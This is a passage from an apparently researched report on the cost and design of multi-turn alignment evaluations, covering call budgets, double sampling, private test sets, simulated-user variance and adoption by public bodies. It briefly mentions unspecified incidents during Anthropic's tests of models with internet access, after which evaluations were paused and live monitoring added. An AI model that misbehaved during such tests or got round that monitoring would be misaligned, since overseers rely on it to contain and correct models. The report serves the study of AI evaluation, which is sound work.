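The number of calls understates the difference, because a model has to process the whole conversation again before each new message. If all messages are equally long, the three models together read about 820 messages per conversation. In a single-turn comparison, they read four: the model reads the prompt, and the judge reads the prompt and two replies. The long test therefore involves about 255 times as much reading in total. AlpacaEval 2's cost would rise from $10 to about $250 if it scaled with the number of calls, or to about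 $2,500 if it scaled with the reading. Storing what a model has already processed can reduce this cost considerably.

Researchers can use cheaper designs if they accept larger gaps in what the test covers:

| Design | Calls per method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations with a simulated user | 41,000 | Real people |
| 1,000 conversations with scripted user messages | 21,000 | Users who react |
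| 200 conversations with a simulated user | 8,200 | Differences between runs |
| 1,000 finished transcripts with one new reply | 2,000 | Users who react and the model's own earlier mistakes |
| 805 single prompts | 1,610 | Everything after the first reply |

Scripts nearly halve the number of calls and give both methods identical user messages, but they can make a test much easier, as they did in SPINE. Finished transcripts, which OpenAI also uses when it replays real traffic, need even fewer calls, but they can't show whether a training method makes a model build on its own errors.

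The third row is probably the best choice for a small budget. It uses a fifth as many calls as the full design, and its effective size falls only from 333 to 200.

Another way to save money is to run many single prompts and only a few long conversations, then use the cheap results to improve the expensive ones. Survey statisticians call this double sampling. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 scenarios continue to turn 20 and the rest end after the first reply. The estimated failure rate at turn 20 is

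$$\hat y=\bar y_{200}+\beta\,(\bar x_{2000}-\bar x_{200})$$

Here $\bar y_{200}$ is the failure rate in the long conversations, and the two $\bar x$ terms are the first-reply failure rates in the full set and in the 200 scenarios. The slope $\beta$, estimated from the long conversations, measures how strongly a first-reply failure predicts a failure by turn 20. If the 200 scenarios were unusually hard on the first turn, the formula lowers the estimate.

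The saving depends on the correlation between first replies and final results. At a correlation of 0.9, the 200 long conversations would be as informative as about 740. At 0.5, they would be only as informative as about 260, and holding 60 more long conversations would take about 2,500 calls, fewer than the 3,600 needed for the 1,800 extra prompts. The method saves calls only above a correlation of about 0.6. If both models give a perfect first reply to every prompt, as several models did on SPINE's stereotype questions, the single prompts add no information.

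Researchers also need long conversations from both methods. If they measured the decline for A and applied it to B, they would be assuming that both methods get worse at the same rate, which is what they are trying to test.

Keeping scenarios private can keep a test useful for longer, though it doesn't reduce the number of model calls. Anthropic recommends new and varied test data because a model may recognise questions from its training. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, withheld the data for DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

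Keeping the prompts secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. One compromise would be to replace 50 of the 200 scenarios in each round and publish the ones removed. Outsiders could then check the published scenarios for errors, and evaluators could use the 150 that remain as a baseline to tell whether the new ones are harder.

### Objections to the longer test

A result from this design depends on which model plays the user, as Seshadri and colleagues found with their simulated customers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University says that broadening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variance to the result. She calls the situation "a mess". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that the features that make agents useful, such as adapting over many turns,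 also make them harder to evaluate.

Using one simulated user for both methods keeps the comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that user, so it would be better to use several. With five trained copies and five simulated users, the researchers could test each copy with each user in 40 scenarios, for a total of 1,000 conversations. They would then report the gap between methods for each user. If the method that does better changes from user to user, neither is better overall.

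This would not satisfy every critic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested a model. That problem is at least as serious for a test of 805 single prompts, which has no variance among users because it includes no users.

Small laboratories can fairly complain about the cost. University researchers can run large conversation tests, as the 48,540 conversations in ImpactBench show, but a group comparing ten methods, each with five trained copies, would pay much more. It could use single prompts to eliminate clearly bad methods, then compare the best two or three over 20 turns. This could wrongly eliminate a method that starts poorly but doesn't get worse as the conversation continues, though many bad first replies are already a serious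 fault. Groups could also share trained models, as the SimPO team did.

Cost is a bigger obstacle to testing models that can act. After incidents during its own tests, Anthropic strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, according to Ryan. It also introduced live monitoring for web-search tests that still need a connection. A university group may be unable to provide such safeguards, so these tests may have to be run by large companies and public institutes.

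Researchers will also tune their methods to any new test that becomes important. *SaFeR-Steer* used the same process to generate its training and test conversations, so this can happen as easily with long tests as with short ones. Researchers should therefore use one set of scenarios and simulated users for tuning and another for the final test. An outside group could hold the second set and test each method on it once. Tuning could still fit a method to the general style of simulated users, so its developers would need to confirm important results with real people.

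### Adoption by public bodies

A short search found no standards body or public institute that requires or has adopted turn-by-turn reporting of alignment results, though it could easily have missed one. The closest development is general international guidance on evaluation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that a network of public institutes had completed its first best-practice document. The network's ten members, which include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union, also discussed problems in evaluating agents.

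*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. It describes the benchmark as the first from a research agreement between Scale AI and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The developers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. DualChem measures more than a simple refusal rate, but it is not a standard for reporting how behaviour changes over a conversation.

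Industry has adopted part of what Anthropic recommends. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing and reducing model risks, on 1 December. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses the accompanying list of risks in a safety index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so developers can check whether stronger safeguards have made a model less useful. However, the index is a commercial leaderboard, and no public body requires anyone to use it.
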